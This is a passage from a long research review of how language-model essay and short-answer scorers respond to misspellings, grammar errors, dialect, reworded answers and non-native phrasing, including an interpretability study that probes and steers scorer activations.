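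Three graduate students in linguistics read each pair without seeing the essays or knowing which feedback belonged to which version. For misspelled essays, for instance, they had to say which feedback pointed out spelling errors more clearly or more often. They could also answer that the two were similar or that they were uncertain. The majority vote decided each pair:

| Change to the essay | Correctly identified | Change in GPT-4's mark |
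|---|---|---|
| Complex wording | 100% | +0.67 |
| Word order swapped | 80% | −0.56 |
| Errors corrected | 72% | +0.61 |
| Words misspelled | 68% | −0.71 |
| Agreement broken | 48% | −0.27 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | 40% | −0.14 |
| Simpler wording | 32% | −0.09 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | 20% | −0.23 |

The four changes that affected the marks most were also the four that the annotators identified most often. But the percentages are rough because there were only 25 pairs for each change. The 48% for agreement errors represents 12 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 66%.

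GPT-4 may have detected the added errors even when annotators could not identify the change from its feedback. Many of the original essays already contained agreement errors, and GPT-4 often criticised them in its feedback on both versions. In one original, for example, it corrected "kids finds parks activity enjoyable". If GPT-4 repeats the same criticism for the damaged essay with a different example, the annotators cannot tell the two sets of feedback apart. In nearly all the pairs where they did not identify the change, they judged the feedback similar, were uncertain or did not reach a majority. They rarely chose the wrong version. Counting how many of the added errors GPT-4 listed would test more directly what it had detected.

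It is also uncertain how closely the comments are connected to the mark. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that language models tend to give lower marks when their comments identify more problems. The problems could be determining the mark, but a model that arrived at the two separately would also give weak essays both low marks and long lists of problems. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) raises the same concern about rubric-based explanations in general, which may justify a grade afterwards without reflecting how it was reached. GPT-4 wrote its feedback after giving the mark, so a comment about broken agreement is evidence that it could detect the error, but not that the error lowered the mark.

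## Language models told to ignore grammar

The rubrics in *Beyond Agreement* covered language, so the models had good reason to take marks off for errors. A history teacher, though, might want a mark for the argument alone, and can ask a prompted LLM scorer for one. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) tested whether two models would follow such an instruction.

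### One answer in four styles

The researchers wrote 20 questions in mathematics, 20 in Python programming and 20 that asked for an argumentative essay on a social topic. They answered each correctly in standard English, then rewrote each answer in three ways. One version had grammar errors, including spelling mistakes, missing articles and run-on sentences. Another was informal, as in "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". The last imitated non-native phrasing, as in "2x is becoming 8".

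Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 72B, from Alibaba, are open models from 2024. Each marked all 240 answers once, in whole numbers from 1 to 10. The prompt contained a rubric for correctness and completeness, and instructions to take nothing off for mistakes in grammar, spelling or punctuation, for style, or for informal or non-standard English. The correct penalty for a rewrite that kept the content was therefore zero.

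These are the results for the essays:

| Rewrite | Llama: penalty | Llama: essays marked lower | Llama: d | Qwen: penalty | Qwen: essays marked lower | Qwen: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 12 of 20 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 6 of 20 | 0.64 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 19 or 20 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 2.92 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 19 or 20 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 19 or 20 | 2.29 |

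All six penalties are statistically significant. They range from 3% of the scale for Qwen's grammar penalty to 21% for Llama's penalty for informal language.

The paper does not report how many essays were marked lower, but the numbers can be worked out from its other figures. Its Cohen's d must be the version based on the standard deviation of the changes, since only that version fits the published p-values. Llama's mean grammar penalty of 0.60 over 20 essays is 12 marks in total. If marks are whole numbers, a d of 1.19 is possible only if 12 essays lost one mark each and the other eight kept the same mark. The same reasoning shows that no essay gained a mark in any of the six comparisons. Random variation between runs would normally have raised some marks too, unless the original essays already had the maximum.

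### How far the two models agree

Both models penalised all three rewrites, with the smallest penalty for grammar errors and the largest for informal language. But Llama's penalty was twice Qwen's for grammar errors and about one and a half times Qwen's for the other two.

The factor of two is a rough estimate because it is based on 12 essays against 6, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 0.36 to 0.84 for Llama and 0.08 to 0.52 for Qwen). The order of the three rewrites also depends on the measure. Qwen's largest effect by d is for non-native phrasing, because Qwen took exactly one mark off 18 of the 20 essays, and such uniform changes produce a high d.

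Jadhav and colleagues suggest that Qwen's more multilingual training may have softened its penalty for non-native phrasing. Their results don't support this well. If training were the main reason the models differ, the gap between them should be widest for non-native phrasing, but in relative terms it is narrowest there. Qwen also took an average of 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing, its only significant penalty outside the essays. Llama's average change on the same answers was at most 0.05 points, judging by its overall average.

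Grammar errors did not lower Llama's mathematics scores on average, and most other penalties in mathematics and programming were close to zero. The researchers attribute this to the task, since a model can recognise a correct solution however the student words it, while an essay needs an overall judgement. This is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways. Both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, which left little variation to measure. A short solution also has room for fewer errors than an essay, and the researchers do not report how many errors each answer contained.

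### Could the rewrites have lost content?

Jadhav and colleagues say that the rewrites strictly preserved the content, but they report no check of this, and no human marked the rewritten essays. Rewriting an essay in slang can easily change its argument. In an invented example, "Uniforms may reduce bullying in some schools" could become "uniforms totally stop bullying", which is a stronger and less defensible claim. A marker who ignored style completely might still give the second version a lower mark. Grammar errors are less likely to change what an essay claims, so the grammar penalties, though smaller, are probably better evidence that the models failed to follow the instruction.

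The study also used few essays, all written by the researchers. Their marks for the answers in the study ranged from 7 to 10, so the results do not show what happens to weak essays. The researchers report that all the essay effects are "large", which they define as a d above 0.8, but Qwen's grammar effect is 0.64, which the abstract correctly calls medium.

### The same instruction on real essays

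Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with GPT-4o in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*. They took 5,875 essays from ASAP, the American school collection that Kabra and colleagues used, and asked GPT-4o to mark each one from 0 to 100 "based on content, ignoring language errors". Their program added spelling errors, replaced English nouns with Spanish ones, substituted Spanish cognates (such as "océano" for "ocean") or mixed the two languages within phrases. It made each kind of change to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the eligible words or phrases.

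The model also marked every original essay twice, which gives the baseline that Jadhav and colleagues lack. The researchers divided the essays into four groups by their first mark. They then compared how much the marks changed after the text was damaged with how much they changed between the two markings of the undamaged text. In every group, the average penalty was higher than this baseline for all four kinds of damage. The penalty tended to grow with the amount of damage and was larger for essays with higher original marks.

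Spelling errors had the largest effect, but the spelling test also changed far more words, because its 20% was taken from all the words in an essay and not just the nouns. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o penalises a single misspelling more than a single Spanish noun.

In the lowest group, the average mark rose after every kind of change except spelling errors. Some essays are in this group partly because GPT-4o happened to give them an unusually low first mark, so they tend to get a higher mark the second time even if nothing has changed. When GPT-4o marked the unchanged originals again, they gained more than the damaged essays did. Without this baseline, the damage would have seemed to raise the marks of weak essays.

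Changes in individual marks varied widely. After 40% of eligible words were replaced with cognates, one essay in the lowest group went from 15 to 60 and another from 45 to 0. These are among the most extreme of 1,767 essays, and the model marked each damaged version only once. But the changes in marks were more spread out than the baseline in nearly every comparison, so the damage also made marks less predictable. Some essays gained marks even with 80% of their words misspelled. The share that did was at least 3% if the researchers calculated their test statistic in the usual way.

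Errors that a program inserts may not resemble the errors of real learners. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing real emails from learners of Japanese with native speakers' rewrites. Six language models, which weren't told who had written the emails, rated the learners' versions lower, with the largest gap in fluency. They also rated the learners themselves as less competent and less warm. However, the models were rating emails rather than marking essays, and the rewrites may differ slightly from the originals in register as well as correctness.

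Marks for unaltered essays are harder to interpret. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that GPT and Llama models gave lower marks than humans did to longer essays with minor errors in grammar or spelling. Gayed found that the fine-tuned Gemma model gave higher marks to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages in the same TOEFL band. The bands are broad, so the speakers of European languages may have written better essays. The original half-point marks or a second human rating could show whether they did.

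### Did the instruction make any difference?

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the models' associations between style and quality are encoded in their weights and that prompting cannot fully override them. Their experiment can't establish this, because they tried only one prompt. They also did not have the same essays marked without the two instructions, so the instructions may have removed most of a larger penalty or had no effect. Meng and colleagues also used a single prompt. Both studies support a narrower finding, that a penalty can remain after a model is told to ignore language, and this matters to teachers who rely on such an instruction.

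To measure the effect of the instruction, a tester needs marks for the original and damaged versions of each essay, both with and without the instruction. Subtracting the penalty with the instruction from the penalty without it shows how much the instruction reduced the penalty.

Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, used this design with GPT-4o on mathematics answers. They collected 394 answers, mostly from schools in the southern United States, containing grammatical features of African American English such as "you is" or "they be", which are regular in the dialect and not mistakes. They then made a second version of each answer with one such feature changed to standard English. They used two prompts, one that did not mention dialect and one that described four dialect features and told the model not to grade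 on them.

The dialect feature made almost no difference to scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, answers that kept it scored 0.02 points lower with the first prompt and 0.03 higher with the second. Neither difference is significant, and the confidence interval for the first prompt allows a penalty of at most 0.13 points, or 3% of the scale. The instruction therefore had hardly any penalty to remove.

The second prompt raised marks by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardised ones. Siedahmed and colleagues think part of the increase comes from the model ignoring other dialect features and typing errors, which remained in many of the standardised answers. But the prompts also had different rubrics. The first required a "complete explanation or justification" for full marks, while the second only required the work to be complete and correct. The easier rubric could account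 for some or all of the increase.

Standardising also changed the meaning of some answers. One student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", and the standardised version has "any one can pay more than 12$", which means the opposite. If there are many such cases, the comparison reflects differences in mathematical content as well as dialect.

Siedahmed and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies in which Ocumpaugh and others tested GPT-4 on essays. The model's bias against dialect features shrank but did not disappear when the prompt described those features and asked the model to treat the essays as if students had been told to write in their own voice. This fits the weaker reading of Jadhav and colleagues' result, in which prompting helps but some penalty remains.

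A result from one prompt may also not carry over to another model. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 prompts on each of three models, using 153 undergraduate psychology essays. The prompts varied in how detailed the marking criteria were, what they said about the usual spread of marks, and how they told the model to reach its decision. The detail of the criteria explained 57% of the variation in Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy between prompts, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. With only 27 prompts per model, the percentages are imprecise. The study did not add errors to the essays or tell the models to ignore language, so it does not show which wording would reduce a penalty. Its results suggest that a tester should try several wordings on each model before concluding that prompting fails.

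### Newer models

There appears to be no 2026 study that adds grammatical errors or dialect features to a set of student essays and has current frontier models mark them. The closest test of recent general-purpose models uses research papers. (A purpose-built scorer based on GPT-5.X models tolerated a good deal of misspelling in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), but it marks content.)

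In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One version imitated native academic English, with a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences, and another imitated non-native academic English. Both had to be grammatical. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

None of the six models showed a significant preference. GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher for 17% of the papers, the non-native version higher for 14%, and the two versions equally for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly favoured the non-native version, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was almost evenly split. Praise for presentation was more common in reviews of the native versions, so the difference affected the models' comments even though it barely changed their ratings.

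This doesn't contradict the penalties of 0.90 and 1.35 that Jadhav and colleagues found for non-native phrasing, because their rewrites contained misused articles and phrases like "is becoming", while these contained no errors. The newer models may be more tolerant, or they may have had less to penalise.

For 126 of the papers, Vasu and colleagues also told the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.2 times. The prompt can therefore determine whether the same kind of text gets a language penalty. This is evidence against the penalty being fixed in a model's weights, although instructions may be better at creating a preference than at removing one.

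Another pair of rewrites changed how confident the papers sounded. All six models gave lower average ratings to the versions with more cautious words, such as "appears" in place of "is", by between about 0.1 and 0.8 points, or 1% to 9% of the scale. When the researchers added only the cautious words to the confident versions, ratings fell significantly for all three proprietary models they tested. A reviewer could reasonably treat a more cautious sentence as a weaker claim, so some of this penalty may be for the change in meaning. Even so, small changes of wording affected these models more consistently than non-native phrasing did.

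The only test of newer models on an essay with actual errors is an informal one from a newsletter, *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades*. The writer, who is not a linguist, rewrote one average essay to include errors typical of second-language writers, such as "informations" and "must to go". Two versions of GPT-5.2 and two of GPT-4o each marked it 20 times under a lenient rubric and 20 times under a strict one. Both rubrics gave up to 4 points for organisation, up to 4 for evidence and up to 2 for conventions, which include grammar.

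All four models gave the damaged essay a lower total. GPT-4o-mini and both versions of GPT-5.2 took marks off only for conventions, as the rubric required. The full-size GPT-4o also took off 0.45 points for organisation and 0.65 for evidence, although the argument had not changed. Newer models may be better at keeping a language penalty out of the other marks, but GPT-4o-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, did so too. The test used a single essay, with 40 runs per model, so it is weak evidence of how the models would treat other essays.

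## Scorers built to judge content: misspellings, harder words and synonyms

In the tests by Jadhav and colleagues, prompted models took marks off for language even when told not to. Another approach is to build a scorer that doesn't measure language. Acuity Insights' *Professional Skills Development Manual* (2026) describes one for a situational judgment test, in which students learn about an awkward situation and type what they would do. In a sample question, two friends who lead a group project disagree over its schedule, and the student explains how they could have worked better with the group. Answers can be up to 200 words long, and spelling and grammar aren't supposed to count.

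### Two steps from the answer to the mark

Walsh, Ivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills* that the features essay scorers usually use, such as grammar and organisation, don't directly relate to most of the skills a situational judgment test measures.

Acuity's scorer works in two steps, and only the first uses language models. The company wrote 44 prompts, each for judging one feature of an answer, such as how well it considers other people's perspectives. The scorer uses between three and eight of these prompts for each question. With each prompt, a model receives the scenario, the question and the answer, and returns a level for that feature with a reason. A regression model then combines the levels into a mark from 1 to 5, which can include decimals. The company fitted a separate regression for each question, using human-marked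 answers from 910 test takers.

An invented example shows how this could shield the mark from surface errors. Suppose a question uses three features, each with a level from 0 to 2, and the fitted formula is:

mark = 1 + 0.8 × perspectives + 0.7 × justification + 0.5 × practical steps

A misspelling can affect the mark only by changing a judge's decision. An answer with levels of 2, 1 and 1 gets 3.8, and the mark stays there if ten misspellings leave all three levels unchanged. If they lead the justification judge to lower its level from 1 to 0, the mark drops to 3.1. Even if the human markers had deducted marks for bad spelling, the regression could not link that deduction to the number of errors, because it has no error count as an input.

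Misspellings can still affect a content score, because a judge might find a badly spelled argument less convincing. A judge that rarely uses the ends of its scale will also often give an answer the same level before and after errors are added. When Walsh and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a basic prompt, it rated the justification in 59.9% of 162 answers as "reasonable" and put almost none at either end of the scale. Acuity has since tuned its judges on answers rated by people. Their average QWK with human raters is 0.548, almost the same as the 0.550 between two humans.

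### Misspelling a third of the letters

In 2026, two of the company's researchers tested the scorer on about 545 answers, with GPT-5.X models as the judges. They added more and more misspellings to the answers and measured the extent by the character error rate. This is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to restore the original, divided by the original's length. The average mark barely changed up to a rate of 30% and fell meaningfully only at 35%.

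This invented sentence has 40 characters, so four wrong letters make a rate of 10% and 14 make a rate of 35%:

| Character error rate | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 0% | They should ask the group for its views. |
| 10% | They shoild ask tha groop for its viaws. |
| 35% | Tjru shiukf asj rhe gtoip fir ots vuewd. |

At 10%, half the words contain an error, but the sentence is easy to follow. At 35%, every word contains one, and a reader who saw only that version would have to decipher it. The researchers think the models could still interpret heavily misspelled answers well enough to follow their instructions.

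Students usually make far fewer errors than this. Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017), in *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, checked about 10,000 words of American school students' short answers by hand and found that about 3% were misspelled. If each misspelling has one or two wrong letters, the character error rate is around 1%. They also found no significant correlation between an answer's rate of misspelling and the teacher's mark, so the human markers seem to have ignored spelling.

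The damage was also heavier than in *Beyond Agreement*, which misspelled about 15% of the words and found that GPT-4 lowered TOEFL essay scores by a fifth of the scale. If the errors are random, a character error rate of 10% damages about 41% of five-letter words. Acuity's scorer tolerated this error rate and much higher ones, but its task gives it no reason to penalise spelling, whereas the TOEFL rubric covers language.

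Because so much damage had little effect on the marks, the scorer might have been ignoring the answers' content altogether. To check, the researchers paired answers with the wrong questions. When the new question tested a different skill, the average mark fell from 3.11 to 1.69, a drop of 36% of the scale, and the share of answers with the lowest possible mark rose from 3.7% to 35%. When it tested the same skill, the average fell only to 2.38. The scorer does respond to content, but an answer to the wrong question can still earn a fair number of marks if it shows the right kind of skill.

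The misspelling result concerns one test, and both researchers work for the company that runs it. They warn that the result may not hold for scorers with weaker models. Individual marks may have risen or fallen even though the average stayed flat. The experiment changed letters, so it does not show how the scorer would respond to agreement errors or scrambled word order.

### Harder and simpler words

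The same researchers rewrote the answers at different levels of difficulty. They measured difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word comes out at about grade 10. These are the averages for some of the versions, where a minus sign in the last column means a penalty:

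| Reading grade | Words | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Mark | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 3.00 | −0.09 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 16.8 | 1.4 | 3.10 | −0.01 |
| 10.5 (original) | 54.0 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 3.11 | – |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 20.9 | 1.8 | 3.22 | +0.10 |

The hardest version comes closest to testing harder words alone, because its sentences are no longer than the originals' and its higher reading grade comes entirely from longer words. Its marks rose by 0.11, or 3% of the scale, whereas complex wording in *Beyond Agreement* raised marks by up to 41% of the scale.

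The simplest version scored 0.22 points lower than the originals, or 5.5% of the scale. It was also 22% shorter, so some answers may have lost content along with their long words. One example suggests that simplification need not lower the score when the content survives. The researchers rewrote a 62-word answer about the group project from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5, turning an "outlined" timeline into a simple plan with dates. The new version had 68 words, and both scored 4.6.

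The researchers conclude that the scorer largely ignores vocabulary and sentence structure. That is fair for the middle of the range, where marks hardly differ. Across the whole range, though, they rise from 2.89 to 3.22, and the confidence intervals for both extremes exclude zero. A small preference for harder language, or for the detail that came with it, seems to remain. (These values of d use the spread of the marks, not of the changes, so they should not be compared with those of Jadhav and colleagues.)

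### Synonyms in short science answers

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, which researchers at Purdue University posted in January 2026, tested a simpler kind of content scorer. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 72B, the model Jadhav and colleagues also used, a science question, a reference answer and a student's answer, and asked it to choose a label. They did not train the model further, and their prompt gave no instructions about spelling or grammar.

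The questions and answers came from SciEntsBank, a public collection labelled by experts. Its two-label scheme marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and its five-label scheme marks each as correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. On unaltered answers, Qwen chose the expert's label 76% of the time under the two-label scheme and 57% under the five-label scheme.

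The researchers then used a program to alter the students' answers. Typing errors, misread letters like those from scanning a page, and added filler words all lowered the model's accuracy, though less than synonym replacement did. Adding hyphens or paraphrasing the answer made almost no difference or improved accuracy slightly. The paper shows the sizes of these changes in a bar chart without exact figures.

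The paraphrasing result suggests that new wording isn't a problem as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. The paper's appendix gives two correct answers that the model rejected after synonym replacement, and in both, the replacement words were badly wrong.

In the first, students were asked what happens in a circuit when someone closes a switch. One wrote "The motor will go on", which the model accepted. The program changed this to "The alarm will go off", and the model rightly marked it wrong because the circuit had no such alarm. The program changed only two words, but the answer had only five, and one of the two named the thing the question was about.

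The second question asked students to interpret a scratch test that showed topaz to be the hardest of several minerals. The student wrote that "it cannot get scratched by none of the scratching materials". The model accepted this despite the double negative, so it did not require standard grammar. The program replaced 10 of the 32 words, producing phrases such as "none others them same materials" and "can gotten scratched". Hardly any of the replacements were synonyms; for example, "and" became "or", and "scratching" became "same".

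The model's explanation for rejecting the new version included the claim that the student had chosen quartz instead of topaz, but neither version mentions quartz. The garbled grammar may have made the answer hard to interpret, but we can't use a false explanation to determine whether the grammar, the changed meaning or something else led to the rejection.

### Why lower accuracy is not a penalty

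Accuracy, the share of answers on which the model's label matches the expert's, can change separately from the penalty. An invented set of 100 answers, 60 of them correct, shows how:

| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Accuracy | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 50 | 14 | 76% | 64 |
| After damage, scorer 1 | 44 | 14 | 70% | 58 |
| After damage, scorer 2 | 50 | 20 | 70% | 70 |
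| After damage, scorer 3 | 45 | 9 | 76% | 54 |

Scorers 1 and 2 lose the same amount of accuracy, but Scorer 1 accepts fewer damaged answers and Scorer 2 accepts more. Scorer 3 has the largest penalty, yet its accuracy doesn't change. The two rejected answers in the appendix show that Qwen sometimes penalised a replacement, but we can't tell from the fall in accuracy how often it did so or how often a replacement helped a wrong answer.

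Scores could also rise, because Qwen sometimes gave credit for content that was missing from an answer. When the researchers replaced students' answers with the single word "solution", the model labelled 4.6% of them correct and another 5% partially correct. In one case it credited the student with an explanation that appeared only in the reference answer.

Another limitation of the accuracy figures is that each altered answer kept the label the expert had given the student's original. When the model rejected the answer about the alarm, this counted as a mistake, although the researchers observe that the model was right. Some of the accuracy lost to "synonyms" therefore reflects correct rejections of answers whose meaning had changed.

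Random variation may also explain some of the changed verdicts. In a separate test, the researchers ran the model ten times on each unaltered answer and accepted a label only if enough runs agreed. At the strictest setting, which in effect required all ten to agree, 85.6% of answers passed when there were two possible labels and 54% when there were five. The remaining answers got different labels on different runs, even though their text had not changed.

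### Why misspellings hurt one scorer more than the other

Typing errors lowered Qwen's accuracy, while Acuity's scorer was little affected by misspelling much worse than most students would produce. Part of this contrast may come from the use of different measures. If typing errors had raised as many of Acuity's marks as they lowered, the average would have stayed the same, but agreement with human marks would have fallen.

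The length of the answers probably matters too. Acuity's answers averaged 54 words, so an idea lost in one sentence may survive in another, whereas a five-word answer has no room to repeat it. Acuity's scorer also combines the levels given by several judges, so a change in one level moves the mark only part of the way. Qwen gave a single label, and with two labels any change moves the mark from one end of the scale to the other.

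The tasks differ in how much depends on a single word. An answer about teamwork can say "timetable" or "schedule" and show the same consideration for the group, but in a science answer "motor" may be the fact that the marker is checking. A content scorer should react when a replacement changes that fact. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, which used 996 SciEntsBank answers, the newer models GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen gave correct answers an average of about 3 out of 4 and contradictory ones between 1.1 and 1.5. A word swap that turns a correct answer into a contradictory one should therefore lower the score substantially.

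Misspellings can also make a key word unrecognisable to a scorer. Horbach and colleagues tested an older type of content scorer, a classifier that looked for particular words and short sequences of letters. The letter sequences helped because a misspelling like "expirment" still shares "exp" and "men" with "experiment". Correcting the misspellings in the test answers by hand left agreement with human marks (QWK) unchanged at 0.68. Agreement dropped when the researchers added many more errors, and dropped further when the errors were all in content words. Random errors also lowered agreement more than misspellings copied from real students, so tests that use random typing errors may exaggerate the effect of real misspellings.

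The effects of training and model choice are harder to separate. Acuity tuned each judge with examples and fitted the final marks to human ones, while Qwen had only a short prompt. The GPT-5.X models are also newer than Qwen 2.5. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analysed 890 results from short-answer scoring and found that generative models agreed with human markers less well than models with a BERT-style encoder. Hardy suspects that this is partly because people can often decipher children's phonetic spellings, which are unlike most of the text language models are trained on, but did not test this by altering the spelling of students' answers. Running Qwen 2.5 in Acuity's two-step design, and a GPT-5.X model with the Purdue prompt, would show whether the model or the design does more to stop misspellings and changed words from affecting the mark.

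A scorer that tolerates typing errors may still mark students who struggle with the language unfairly. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) evaluated eleven approaches to scoring students' physics explanations, and its title states the main finding. Weak language in a real explanation may involve more than misspelled words. A student might understand why a ball slows down but leave out the "because" that connects the force to the motion, and a scorer that ignores every spelling mistake could still miss the connection.

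## Is a penalty for grammar really about grammar?

A perturbation test can show that a mark fell after an essay's grammar was damaged, but not how the scorer arrived at the lower mark. The scorer may have judged the grammar separately and deducted marks for it, or the errors may have made the whole essay seem weaker, much as a bad first impression can sway a human marker. To find out which, Chungche Huang, Po-Ya Angela Wang and Shu-Kai Hsieh examined the numbers inside 25 language models while the models marked essays, then altered those numbers to see how the marks changed (*Inside the Scorer*, October 2026).

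The models are all open-weight base models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its internal numbers. A base model has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

The essays come from BESTEP, a test of academic English for college students in Taiwan. Part 1 asks for short factual answers (about 47 words), Part 2 for emails that give an opinion (about 117 words) and Part 3 for an essay (about 214 words). The rubric has six criteria. Grammar and vocabulary apply to every part, while cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task and relevance of the argument apply only to some. Human raters gave each of 75 answers one overall mark.

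### Reading the human mark inside a model

A language model splits a text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the layer calculates from the text so far. The researchers gave each model a grading prompt containing a student's answer and recorded the activations at the last token, where the model would write its mark.

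They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from the activations. Theirs predicts the human mark with a weighted sum:

predicted mark = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers in the activation. Fitting finds the constant b and the weights w that bring the predictions close to the human marks, with a penalty for large weights. With so few essays, a probe could easily memorise the marks, which would inflate the results. The researchers therefore left out one answer at a time, fitted the probe to the others and predicted the missing mark.

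R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average mark, and negative if they are worse. At each model's best layer, R² averaged 0.43 for Part 1, 0.63 for Part 2 and 0.77 for Part 3. The researchers also shuffled the human marks 1,000 times to see how well a probe could do by luck. After a correction for searching many layers, the real result beat chance in all 25 models for Part 3, 22 for Part 2 and only 9 for Part 1.

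So the activations contain information that correlates with the human mark, at least for the longer tasks. But a probe, like a scorer, could do well by tracking an essay's length rather than its quality. The model also may not use this information. R² typically fell by about a third between the best layer and the last one, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and part, the last layer's predictions were worse than guessing the average mark.

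Other work has found a similar gap between what a model represents and the score it gives. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models as they scored summaries. Probes using a few dozen internal features usually agreed with expert ratings better than the models' own scores did.

### A direction for each kind of damage

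To find out how a model represents grammar, the researchers needed pairs of essays that differed only in grammar. They took 26 answers with high marks and had Llama 3.3 70B damage each one separately for every criterion in its part, which produced 104 damaged versions. The instructions quoted the rubric's description of a low mark on the chosen criterion and told the model to preserve everything else, including the meaning. This is the start of one passage from Part 1:

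| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Three tours will be given. What should I prepare for the training? |
| Grammar damaged | Three tour will be give. What I should prepare for the training? |
| Spelling and punctuation damaged | Three tuors will be given. What shoud I prepair for the trainning. |

The grammar version has wrong endings and word order, but every word is spelled correctly. The spelling version keeps the grammar but also loses capital letters later on, as in "i visit". Two trained BESTEP markers, working separately, compared each damaged text with its original and identified the intended criterion all 104 times. So the main damage was easy to recognise, but something else may have changed too.

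For each criterion, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the damaged essays from that of the clean ones, then scaled the result to a length of 1:

v = average clean activation − average damaged activation

d = v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, and d is the criterion's "direction". Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (0.9, 1.2) for clean essays and (0.3, 0.4) after grammar damage. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1 and so is also the direction. If vocabulary damage moved the average to (0.1, 1.2), the difference would be (0.8, 0) and the direction (1, 0). The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

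These are the real similarities between grammar and the other criteria, after an adjustment for noise:

| Criterion compared with grammar | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the argument | −0.10 |
| Relevance to the task | 0.28 |
| Cohesion | 0.39 |
| Vocabulary | 0.49 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 1.00 |

Grammar and vocabulary overlap but are partly separate. In Parts 2 and 3, a criterion's direction was generally more similar to the same criterion's direction in other parts than to the directions of other criteria in the same part. In Part 1, the reverse was true.

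The perfect match between grammar and spelling also comes from Part 1, the only part that marks spelling. Each direction there is based on only five pairs of essays, and the missing capitals show that one kind of damage can introduce some of another. Huang and colleagues therefore do not treat the match as evidence about the models alone.

Directions based on ordinary human marks tend to look more alike. *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of ASAP essays with higher and lower human marks on each criterion. On five of the eight questions, the average similarity between criteria was above 0.8 in all three models compared. But students who get high marks for conventions usually also get high marks for content, so a direction calculated from those marks picks up both. Damaging the same essay on one criterion at a time largely avoids this problem.

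### Pushing the mark up

A direction might exist in the activations without affecting the mark. To test its effect, the researchers used steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α × m × d

Here m is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, sets the strength of the push. In the two-number example, m is 1, so an α of 0.5 moves a grammar-damaged essay from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.8), halfway back to the clean average. The researchers made this change at one layer, for every token in the prompt, and the later layers ran as usual.

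They calculated the mark as the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. If a model gives a probability of 0.2 to a mark of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the expected mark is 4.1. If the push changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the expected mark becomes 4.3, so the effect is 0.2 points.

If grammar affected the mark separately from vocabulary, adding the grammar direction to an essay with grammatical errors should raise its mark more than adding the vocabulary direction. The researchers compared matching and mismatched directions this way across all models, layers and strengths.

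Steering with the matching direction raised the mark by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria, but had no detectable effect for relevance of the argument. Steering with random directions lowered the mark by about 0.1 points, so the gains are not a general effect of disturbing the model.

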